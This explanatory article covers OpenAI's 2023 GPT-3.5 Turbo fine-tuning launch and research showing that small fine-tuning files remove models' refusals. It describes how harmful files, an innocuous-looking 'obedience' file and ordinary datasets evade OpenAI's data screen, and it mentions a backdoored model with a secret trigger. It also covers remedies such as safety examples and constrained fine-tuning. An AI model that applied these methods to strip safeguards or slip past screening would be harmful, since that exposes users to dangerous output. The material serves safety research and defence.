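# OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Fine-Tuning Launch of August 2023 and Its Safety Screening

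## August 2023: the launch and the promise to screen training data

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo, a large language model that generates text, to software developers in March 2023. On 22 August 2023 it began letting customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples to suit their products better. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and OpenAI said it would screen customers' examples for unsafe content. Within two months, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested that screen in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. OpenAI later added checks on the fine-tuned models before it began to close the service.

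Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. OpenAI's customers never receive those weights. They upload a file of examples to the fine-tuning API, OpenAI runs the training on its own machines, and they then send requests to the customised model there. Because OpenAI sees the training data, it could offer to screen it. Meta can't do the same for Llama 2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and train on anything without Meta seeing the data.

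### The model and its refusals

OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* describes GPT-3.5 Turbo as the same model used in ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. The model still powered the free version of ChatGPT when fine-tuning launched, according to Ars Technica's *You can now train ChatGPT on your own documents via API* (2023).

A model of this kind first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of internet text. At that point it will continue almost any text, including text nobody would want from a product. OpenAI (2022) described the next steps for ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the company trained the model to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers, and adjusted the chatbot by reinforcement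 learning so that its answers scored higher.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The fullest account of it concerns GPT-4, the larger model that OpenAI released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* explains that OpenAI could instruct its contractors to reward refusals of certain kinds of request, and that the company also rewarded the model for answering requests known to be safe, because an earlier version had refused too much.

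Safety training gives a model a strong but imperfect tendency to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI warned at ChatGPT's launch that the model would sometimes comply with harmful instructions, and later reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. More importantly, the GPT-4 system card concludes that fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, but the capabilities it acquired in its original training, including the potential to produce harmful content, "remain latent". Safety training makes the model unlikely to use this knowledge but doesn't remove it, so more training could plausibly make the model likely to use it again.

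### What fine-tuning optimises

OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples. Each example has a system prompt (a standing instruction such as "you are a support agent for a bank"), a user's message, and the answer the customer wants the model to give. During training, the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise those probabilities. The algorithm works through the file of examples in small batches, and one pass through the whole file is called an epoch.

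Qi and colleagues write the objective like this:

$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\; \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Here θ is the weights of the original model and Δθ is the change that training makes to them. There are m examples, and in example i the system prompt is s, the user's message is u and the target answer is a. The objective is to find the weight change that minimises the summed negative log-probability of the target answers. If the original model would have produced a target answer with probability 0.01, that example adds about 4.6 to the sum. It adds about 0.7 if training raises the probability to 0.5, and nothing if the probability reaches 1.

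The formula has no term for preserving the model's old refusals. A refusal affects the sum only if the customer's file contains one as a target answer. If the file holds 200 polite replies about late parcels, the sum is the same whether or not the tuned model would still refuse to help with a fraud, because none of the examples involve fraud. The original weights θ are only the starting point for training.

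That starting point offers some protection. A short training run on a small file may not change the weights much, and much of the old behaviour can survive because nothing in the file trains against it. But this protection is a side effect, and one has to measure how much of the behaviour survives. OpenAI could have added a penalty for drifting away from the original model's answers, or mixed its own refusals into every customer's file, but it announced neither.

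### What customers could do, and at what price

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023) covered the launch the day it happened. OpenAI named three uses from its private beta: businesses could make the model follow instructions more reliably, such as always answering in German; get output in a fixed format that other software can read, such as JSON; and give the model their brand's tone. These are all modest changes to how the model responds, but OpenAI also said that in early tests a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo had matched or beaten the basic GPT-4 on certain narrow tasks.

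Fine-tuning also saved money on long prompts. A company that had been sending a page of instructions with every request could train those instructions into the model, and early testers had cut their prompts by up to 90% this way. The fine-tuned model could handle 4,000 tokens, roughly 3,000 English words and double the limit of OpenAI's earlier fine-tuned models. Customers would own the data they sent in and got out, and neither OpenAI nor anyone else would use it to train other models. (Ownership did not mean that OpenAI would leave the data unread, since screening requires some system to read it.)

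Training cost $0.008 per 1,000 tokens, charged for each pass through the file. In OpenAI's example, a 100,000-token file trained for three epochs, or passes, cost $2.40. Using the finished model cost $0.012 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.016 per 1,000 of output, compared with the flat $0.002 per 1,000 that OpenAI had charged for the ordinary model in March. Three epochs of training on a 5,000-token file cost 12 cents, so the price would not deter anyone from trying a harmful file, or twenty variations on it.

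OpenAI planned to offer fine-tuning for GPT-4 that autumn. Its safety assessment of the model, published in March 2023, had placed custom fine-tuning "explicitly out of scope."

### Why GPT-3 had less to lose

OpenAI had already sold fine-tuning in 2021 for GPT-3, the predecessor of the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI's forum post *Fine-tuning Beta Release* opened fine-tuning of the three smaller versions to every API user and offered it for the largest, Davinci, on application. Staff asked customers to contact them before releasing a fine-tuned model to the public, partly to discuss safety. According to OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (14 December 2021), any API customer could by then train a custom version with a single command and use it as soon as training finished. Fewer than 100 examples were enough to see a benefit.

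OpenAI mentioned no check on the training files in either text, or in its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which described its safeguards at some length: reviews of what customers meant to build, quotas, rate limits, and in-house classifiers for content that broke its rules. VentureBeat also reported that OpenAI provided a content filter to reduce toxic output. The company may have screened training files without announcing it, but the oversight it described in public was of applications and their output.

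That was a reasonable place to put the effort for GPT-3. Customers were fine-tuning base models, which had been trained to predict text but not to refuse requests. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI reminded GPT-3 users that they were dealing with "the raw model", with no filter on biased or negative responses. Bad training data could make such a model worse, but the model had no learned refusals to lose.

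By August 2023 both halves of this arrangement had changed. OpenAI no longer reviewed applications before launch. The changelog in its *Usage policies* records that from 25 October 2022 developers no longer had to wait for approval, and that from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications. In March 2023 OpenAI listed the removal of pre-launch review among its improvements for developers and credited better automated monitoring. Much of the protection had also moved into the model itself, and OpenAI pointed out that safety at that level reduces the burden on monitoring and other outside safeguards. If fine-tuning removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, that burden would return to the outside safeguards, which would have to handle a more capable model without human review before launch.

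### The safety passage

OpenAI devoted two sentences of the announcement to safety. In one, it said that the safe deployment of fine-tuning was very important to it. In the other, it said that to "preserve the default model's safety features", it would pass training data through its Moderation API and a moderation system powered by GPT-4 to detect unsafe data "that conflict with our safety standards".

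OpenAI aimed to keep the fine-tuned model safe by screening its training data. Relying on screening means assuming that a model loses its refusals only by training on text that looks unsafe. If a model can also lose them by training on text that looks fine, even a perfect filter would not be enough to keep it safe. OpenAI did not argue for the assumption, and the training objective gives no particular reason to believe it.

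The standard is vague, too. In the passage, OpenAI did not name its usage policies, the published rules on what customers may not do with its models. "Our safety standards" might have meant those policies, the narrower list of categories in the Moderation API, or an internal document. OpenAI also promised only to "detect" unsafe data and did not say that it would reject it. CIO Dive reported the promise that week in much the same words and with no further detail.

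### How the Moderation API scores a text

The Moderation API is the better documented of the two systems. OpenAI introduced it in August 2022 as a free service that developers could use to check text for sexual, hateful or violent content and for the promotion of self-harm (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling*). *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a paper by the same team, describes the technical side.

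The classifier is a small GPT model whose final layer, which would normally predict the next word, was replaced with eight outputs. Each output gives a score for one category. Five categories are broad: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three single out severe cases: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold and flags any text that scores above it.

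Useful training examples for the classifier were hard to find because most of what customers send is harmless. Self-harm appeared in only 0.04% of sampled prompts. So the team had the current classifier score a large batch of customer traffic, then sent human labellers some random texts, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least sure. In one experiment, about 40% of the texts chosen this way were undesired in some category, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random.

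Markov and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that deserve the flag, recall is the share of bad texts that the classifier catches, and the area summarises the trade-off between them over all thresholds, with 1 as a perfect result. On their public test set the classifier reached 0.97 for sexual content, 0.80 for hate, 0.74 for violence and 0.62 for harassment. They were frank about its weaknesses. It coped badly with misspellings and deliberate disguise, it gave higher hate scores to texts that merely contained the word "gay", and only about 5% of its training samples were in a language other than English. (OpenAI has since replaced this model with one based on GPT-4o, which is more accurate, especially outside English.)

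Two other limits seem more serious for screening training data. First, the categories cover text that is sexual, hateful, violent or harassing, or that promotes self-harm. They do not cover a calm, well-organised explanation of how to launder money, though safety training teaches a model to withhold such illicit advice. Second, the team found that classifiers trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's own traffic because the two kinds of text looked so different. Fine-tuning files differ from both, and OpenAI published no accuracy figures for them.

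### GPT-4 as a reader of policy

A system built on GPT-4 could in principle cover the missing categories, because GPT-4 can apply rules written in ordinary language. One week before the launch, OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) described the procedure. Experts write a policy and label a small set of examples by hand. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy and rewrite it, repeating this until they are satisfied. Policy changes that used to take months could then take hours. For large volumes of text, OpenAI suggested using GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model. It also warned that GPT-4's judgments could carry biases from training and that people should keep checking them.

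The launch's "GPT-4 powered moderation system" may have been based on this. OpenAI did not say so in the announcement, and its earlier post did not discuss fine-tuning data. OpenAI had already combined the Moderation API and GPT-4 with human reviewers to sort user prompts into content categories for GPT-4's own safety training. It mentioned no human reviewers for customers' training files.

GPT-4 is far more flexible than the small classifier, but it would do the same job of judging what a text contains. Predicting how a model will behave after training on that text is a different task, and OpenAI did not claim that either system could do it.

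### What OpenAI left out

The announcement contains no thresholds, so a customer could not tell from it how OpenAI would treat a file with one bad example among ten thousand, or a file with ten bad examples and nothing else. It also contains no error rates, although OpenAI had said at ChatGPT's launch that it expected some false negatives and false positives from the Moderation API. In screening training data, a false negative lets through an example that may damage the model, and a false positive blocks an honest customer.

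OpenAI also did not say whether it would delete the offending examples from a flagged file and train on the rest, refuse the whole file, or send it to a person. Later, an academic studying political discourse tried to fine-tune a newer model, GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI rejected the file. In a forum post, *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, the researcher quoted OpenAI's explanation that the file either contained "too many examples" that violated its usage policies or was an attempt to create outputs that violated them. So by then OpenAI was refusing whole files, tolerating some bad examples, and citing its usage policies as the standard. The researcher's data included crude language from political debate, and the same task had gone through on GPT-3.5, so the rejection looks like a false alarm from a screen that had become stricter or at least different.

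The most consequential omission is that OpenAI did not say in August 2023 that it would test customers' models after fine-tuning. It wanted to preserve the model's safety features, and the direct way to check whether it had is to send the fine-tuned model harmful requests and count the refusals. For GPT-4, OpenAI had already built automated evaluations that measured how readily a model produced hate speech, self-harm advice or illicit advice, and had used them to compare successive versions of the model during training. It could have used the same kind of evaluation on customers' fine-tuned models.

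## October 2023: researchers remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through the public API and measured how often the resulting models fulfilled harmful requests, a check that OpenAI had left out of its announcement. Training on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 1.8% to 88.8%. The researchers released the results on 5 October 2023, about six weeks after the launch, and published the final version at ICLR 2024, a major machine-learning conference.

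### How they measured harm

The researchers had the same access as an ordinary customer and could choose only one training setting, the number of epochs. They used the 0613 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. For comparison, they ran the same experiments on Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model that Meta had also trained to refuse harmful requests.

Their test used 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. The categories include malware, fraud, hate speech, privacy violations and political campaigning. They left out a few prohibited uses, such as unsupervised legal and medical advice, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 already answered most such requests.

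GPT-4 was given the usage policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, and scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (an answer that did exactly what the user wanted, in clear violation of the policy). The harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answer scored 5. This measure is strict, because an answer with prohibited content that did only part of what the user wanted would score 4 and would not count.

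Because one AI model's grades of another may be unreliable, four of the authors scored 400 answers themselves by the same rules. They measured their agreement with GPT-4 using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches and equals 1 when two graders always agree. Kappa was 0.79 for whether an answer was harmful at all and 0.54 on the full five-point scale. Graders with no stake in the paper would have been better, but this is enough agreement to trust a jump of 80 points, though perhaps not a difference of three or four.

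A cruder test that did not involve GPT-4 supported the same conclusion. Qi and colleagues sent some of the models 520 requests from a public collection and searched the answers for stock refusal phrases. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers without such a phrase from 0.4% to 85.0%.

### What the training did to GPT-3.5 Turbo

| Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
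|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| 100 openly harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| 10 examples with no harmful content, 10 epochs | 0% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca (about 50,000 ordinary examples), 1 epoch | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly (about 15,000 ordinary examples), 1 epoch | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues kept each dataset's prompt the same before and after training, so a change of prompt can't explain the rise.

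Each openly harmful example paired a harmful request with an answer that complied. None of these examples appeared in the test, yet the model complied with requests of almost every kind, so the effect went well beyond the ten answers it was trained on. A later policy brief by the same team, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the training removed the refusals that had been covering harmful behaviour already in the model and added no new harmful behaviour. This fits OpenAI's own remark about GPT-4 that harmful capabilities stay latent after safety training.

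Llama 2 also lost many of its refusals. Its harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, and to 80.0% after 100. The ten examples fit into one batch, so five epochs of training made only five small changes to the weights, whereas Meta had used many thousands of examples in its safety training. Qi and colleagues inferred that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. Their experiments suggest this, but they didn't examine the model's internals to confirm it.

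The second file of ten examples contained no harmful requests, harmful answers or offensive words. It was designed to make the model treat obeying the user as its first priority. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose sharply with the number of epochs, from 7.3% after three to 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Llama 2's rate was already 54.2% after three epochs and peaked at 72.1% after five. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo had received the same system prompt and had not fully complied with any request. Any resistance to such prompts that it had learned in safety training did not protect it when it was fine-tuned on similar material.

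### Ordinary data

Researchers commonly use Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, to train models to follow instructions. An OpenAI model generated the answers in Alpaca, and employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly. Neither was designed to weaken a model's refusals, but after one epoch of training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo fully complied with almost a third of the harmful requests.

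Before fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, Qi and colleagues searched the datasets for sensitive phrases and removed 1,902 examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly that seemed related to safety, to imitate a customer who had taken no precautions. The full datasets might have done less damage to the model's safety. But a typical business file about parcels or invoices contains no refusals of harmful requests either, so the altered datasets are probably closer to what customers upload. Such a narrow file might do less damage than tens of thousands of general instructions, and the paper didn't test one.

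Llama 2's harmfulness rate rose less, from 0.3% to 16.1% on Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% on Dolly. A dataset of instructions about images raised it from 0% to 18.8%. These runs used the recommended settings. With larger weight updates and smaller batches, the rate on Alpaca reached 46.4%, so a careless choice of settings could nearly triple it. OpenAI did not let its customers choose those settings.

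GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% after one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca to 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues thought the longer training had probably made the model worse at answering in general, including answering harmful requests. A badly written answer to a harmful request doesn't score 5, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the model refused more often.

Fine-tuning on each ordinary dataset weakened both models' safety more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories. The Moderation API has no category for any of these four.

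The researchers offered two explanations for the effect of ordinary data but tested neither. The first is that a neural network trained on new material can forget what it learned earlier, especially if the new material doesn't use it. The second is a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Safety training has to balance a model's readiness to help against its readiness to refuse, and a file of only helpful answers favors the readiness to help.

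### Which failures a better screen could fix

As far as the researchers could tell, none of their files triggered OpenAI's data screening, but they could see only that training went ahead. OpenAI had promised to detect unsafe data and nothing more, so it may have flagged the files automatically without acting on them.

The researchers then ran the 100 harmful examples through other filters. The public Moderation API flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. Two other public filters, Perspective and Detoxify, flagged fewer of the requests, and the better of the two flagged 27% of the answers. All three tools mainly detect toxic or explicit language. The researchers' own GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples the worst score.

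OpenAI's deployed screen flagged none of the examples, while its public tool flagged about a fifth. Qi and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had made the deployed screen much more conservative about flagging data than the public tool, but OpenAI had published no thresholds that could settle the question. The result from the GPT-4 judge is more awkward for the company. OpenAI had said that its screen used GPT-4, and GPT-4 could plainly recognise the data as harmful when someone gave it the usage policy and asked. The weakness was probably in how OpenAI had set up the screen.

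So OpenAI could have fixed this failure with a stricter screen, but that would have caused more false alarms. Qi and colleagues did not measure how many honest customers' files their judge would have blocked.

A stricter screen of the same kind would not have stopped the ten examples without harmful content, which passed every filter the researchers tried, including the GPT-4 judge. OpenAI could have told GPT-4 to look for files that train a model to be unconditionally obedient, and that would probably have caught this file. But the screen would then have to predict the effect of training, and people who wanted to get past it would change their files in response. Qi and colleagues expected screeners and attackers to keep adapting to each other in this way.

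With Alpaca and Dolly, there is no attacker to catch, and a screen that rejected these datasets would reject the kind of helpful question-and-answer data that fine-tuning is meant to use. Qi and colleagues also pointed out that a malicious customer could search for the harmless datasets that weaken a model's safety most. The problem remained in 2025, when *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* presented an AI auditor that caught some disguised attacks but still had trouble detecting subtle, unintended safety loss from harmless data.

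OpenAI also could not have relied on its Moderation API to catch harmful answers once the fine-tuned model was in use. The API flagged only 10.3% of the test answers from the model trained on 100 harmful examples, while the GPT-4 judge gave 91.8% of the same answers the worst score.

### Remedies

The remedy Qi and colleagues tested most fully was to add safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, to the customer's training file so that fine-tuning also reinforces refusals.

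Adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. Adding ten safety examples to the file with no harmful content cut the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. The gain was smaller with Alpaca, where 500 safety examples cut the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. The researchers did not measure whether the added examples made the models worse at the customer's own task.

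The researchers also recommended testing each model after fine-tuning and withholding any that fail. But these tests can miss hidden behaviour. One model they trained scored 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% when requests contained a secret signal.

A more ambitious idea is to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning. *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), an article by co-author Peter Henderson for Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes an early "self-destructing model". In a restricted experiment, the model worked well at its intended task, but retraining it for a harmful one gave little advantage over starting from scratch. Henderson called the work extremely nascent, and it could not help a company already selling fine-tuning.

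### What the harmfulness rate leaves out

A score of 5 doesn't show whether the model's instructions would work, how much damage they could cause, or whether the user could have found them with a search engine. Qi and colleagues acknowledged this and left measuring real harm to future work with experts in each field. The test also weights a request for campaign material the same as a request for malware.

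There is some evidence that the answers had substance. On MT-Bench, a test of general ability scored from 1 to 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell only from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples. Some answers contained links to real malicious websites. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was a 2023 model of modest ability, and the experiments are much better evidence of how easily fine-tuning removed its refusals than of how dangerous it was without them.

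Those are separate measurements, and OpenAI later made the second one for its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst a user could do with it. The fine-tuned model was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" threshold for biological risk.

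Safety tests can also be unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as established, even with harmless data, but argues that researchers need more reproducible tests before they can make progress against it. The difference between 19.7% and 22.1% in the Alpaca remedy may therefore mean little.

Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publication. They warned readers that the company might add protections in response, which could prevent others from reproducing the attacks. They withheld their test requests and most of the models' answers at first, but included results on a public set of 520 requests so that other researchers had a basis for comparison.

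### Closed and open models

In 2023 policymakers were debating whether to restrict the release of open-weight models, partly on safety grounds. The case for restriction was that anyone can retrain an open model to drop its refusals, while a closed model stays as its developer made it. Qi and colleagues objected that a fine-tuning API removes much of this difference, since customers can pay OpenAI $0.20 to change GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights even though they can't see them.

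Keeping GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights secret did not in itself protect the model. It ended with a higher harmfulness rate than Llama 2 after fine-tuning on the harmful examples, on Alpaca and on Dolly, and its peak rate was also higher in the runs without harmful content. The two models differ in size and training, so these results don't show that closed models are more fragile.

Henderson and colleagues presented the argument to policymakers in January 2024. OpenAI had argued that models such as GPT-3.5 are not high-risk if the provider forbids high-risk uses, assesses the potential for misuse and takes reasonable precautions. A regulator who accepts this is relying on the precautions staying in place, but a customer may be able to remove them in an afternoon. Licensing schemes that require testing before release, such as one then under discussion in the United States, have the same problem because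 fine-tuning changes the model after the test.

According to the paper, fine-tuning APIs bring closed models "closer" to open ones in risk. The brief sometimes goes further and describes the risks as "the same", which seems too strong. A company that runs the training can read the training file, add safety examples, test the result and refuse to serve it. It can also monitor how customers use the model, close an account or withdraw the service altogether. Meta can do none of this once someone has downloaded Llama 2. Only a closed provider could impose a safeguard like the GPT-4 judge that caught all 100 harmful examples. Henderson and colleagues granted that closed models might be better suited to future protections, with some loss of customer privacy, but considered open and closed models roughly equal at the time.

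That seems right for GPT-3.5 Turbo in October 2023, when OpenAI had these advantages and its screen had stopped nothing. But the judgment is about how one company used its powers, and it applies only to models that a company opens to fine-tuning. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) reports that two years later Google offered fine-tuning for several Gemini models, including 2.5 Pro, while Anthropic offered it only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model.

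Henderson and colleagues wanted policymakers to focus less on the distinction between open and closed models and more on how people use them. They asked developers to share their tools for restoring safety after fine-tuning, which most companies kept private. They also asked governments to protect researchers from legal liability for testing models responsibly. Their simplest recommendation was that providers warn customers that fine-tuning may remove a model's refusals.

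The warning matters because a customer might be liable for the harm. Suppose a company fine-tunes GPT-3.5 Turbo on only good lessons to tutor schoolchildren, and the tutor then gives a child dangerous advice that the original model would have refused to give. Qi and colleagues thought it unclear whether anyone would be liable under existing law. If anyone were, the company's fine-tuning might break the causal link to OpenAI and leave the company responsible for a fault it unknowingly introduced. The researchers advised such a company to invest as much in safety as the original developer had, even though its training bill might be only $2.40.

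## November 2023 to 2026: why harmless data can weaken safety, and what reduces the effect

Fine-tuning removed GPT-4's refusals about as easily as GPT-3.5 Turbo's. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), Zhan, Fang and colleagues trained GPT-4 on 340 harmful examples through OpenAI's API and then gave it 59 requests that broke OpenAI's terms of service. The original GPT-4 gave harmful answers to four of them (6.8%), and the fine-tuned model to 56 (94.9%). The fine-tuned model kept nearly all of its general ability, scoring 81.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 82.0% before fine-tuning.

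These figures aren't directly comparable with the 88.8% that Qi and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo. One author graded the answers by hand and counted partly harmful answers as harmful. The test requests came from the same collections as the training requests, which probably raised the rate. Still, the jump from four answers to 56 is far too large for these details to explain.

Zhan and colleagues, who were working with OpenAI, told the company what they had found. OpenAI began filtering some harmful inputs, but the 340 examples still passed when the researchers wrote up the work. A month later, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) described a filter that blocked harmful datasets for GPT-4. Harmless datasets passed, and training on them raised GPT-4's mean harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 on the five-point scale.

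### Safety training and the first few words

The leading explanation of why so little training is enough to weaken safety is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that begins with "I cannot" naturally continues as a refusal. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its opening words.

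The researchers first tried this on base models, which have had no safety training. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the 330 requests from the 2023 study, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0% for the base version of Gemma, an open-weight model from Google.

They then looked for signs that real safety training takes this shortcut. They ran a set of harmful answers through the base and safety-trained versions of each model and compared the two versions' probabilities at each position using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. The safety-trained Llama 2 also recovered poorly from a bad start. When its answer began with the first five tokens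 of a harmful reply, it went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time.

Ordinary safety training gives a model few chances to learn such a recovery. Human trainers don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation, so the reward model rarely has one to penalise.

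Fine-tuning on harmful examples first undoes safety training's effect on the opening words of an answer. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 such examples, the first tokens of the target answers had the lowest probability under the model and the largest effect on the weight updates. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The researchers thought the early tokens may also matter when the data is harmless. That seems plausible, since ordinary training answers start by complying with the request, but the evidence is less direct.

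If shallow safety training causes the weakness, deeper training should reduce it. The team trained Llama 2 further on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The 42.1% figure fell to 2.8%. The model also lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, although harmful data could still undo it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that safety training in stages had a similar deepening effect in three models.

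### Holding the opening tokens in place

Qi, Panda and colleagues also proposed a change to fine-tuning itself. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the target answer without limit. Their version multiplies each token's pull on the weights by a factor that shrinks as the model moves away from its original behaviour:

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

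Here y_t is the token at position t of the target answer, x is the request, π_aligned is the probability the original safety-trained model gives that token, and π_θ is the probability the model gives it now. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training the two probabilities are equal, so the logarithm is zero, the factor is 1, and training proceeds as usual. The constant β_t sets how quickly the factor then falls.

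The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. This makes it hard for the model to learn new openings but still lets it learn new content after them. For example, if training has made the third token ten times as likely as it was originally, the factor is about 0.02, and further training has little effect on that token. For the thirtieth token, the same increase leaves the factor at about 0.89.

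The harmfulness rates for Llama 2 were as follows.

| Training data | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples that teach absolute obedience | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School maths problems | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

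The constraint barely reduced performance on summaries and database queries, but it lowered accuracy on the maths problems from 41.7% to 37.4%. For Gemma, the difference between harmful and ordinary data was larger. Harmful examples raised its rate to 81.6%, while none of the three ordinary datasets took it above 2.9%, even without the constraint. The effect of harmless data on safety evidently depends a good deal on the model and the dataset.

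OpenAI could impose this constraint on every fine-tuning job it runs.

### What survives the training

Two studies from 2026 suggest that a model trained on harmless data can still recognize harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) reports that such training leaves the model's perception of harm intact but makes it more compliant in general. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two small open-weight models on 100 examples from Alpaca. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Training on ten safety examples then reduced the rate to 0%, and 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000 Alpaca examples.

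Such a quick recovery would be surprising if the model had to learn from scratch what to refuse. Guo and colleagues locate the fault in the network's last layers, where a judgment that a request is harmful would normally turn into a refusal. To test this, they copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the start of an answer, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. But the final layer feeds almost directly into the choice of the next token, so copying it would restore most behaviours whatever had gone wrong in earlier layers. The quick recovery is better evidence for their account, though it also fits that of Qi, Panda and colleagues, which concerns positions in the answer rather than layers of the network.

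*DataShield* proposes finding and removing the harmless examples that weaken safety most. But when Guo and colleagues chose 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety training, Llama's rate still rose to at least 52%. A filter could reduce the damage, but these experiments suggest it is unlikely to prevent all of it.

### How much of the loss is avoidable

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) attributed much of the loss of safety to poor training choices. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on the Dolly dataset and measured how often its responses to harmful requests contained no stock refusal phrase. The rate was 15.96% with ordinary settings. Adjusting the batch size (the number of examples behind each update), the learning rate (the size of the update) and the number of epochs lowered it to 4.62% with no loss of general ability. A further technique,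 which keeps a running average of the weights so that the model drifts less from its starting point, lowered it to 2.70%. On Alpaca, the rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08% with adjusted settings and to 3.08% with the running average. A third instruction dataset, ORCA, did almost no damage to safety even with ordinary settings.

Qi and colleagues had already seen that careless settings worsen the safety damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca, but every combination they tried left the fine-tuned Llama 2 with a far higher harmfulness rate than the original. Kim and colleagues searched more widely for gentle settings.

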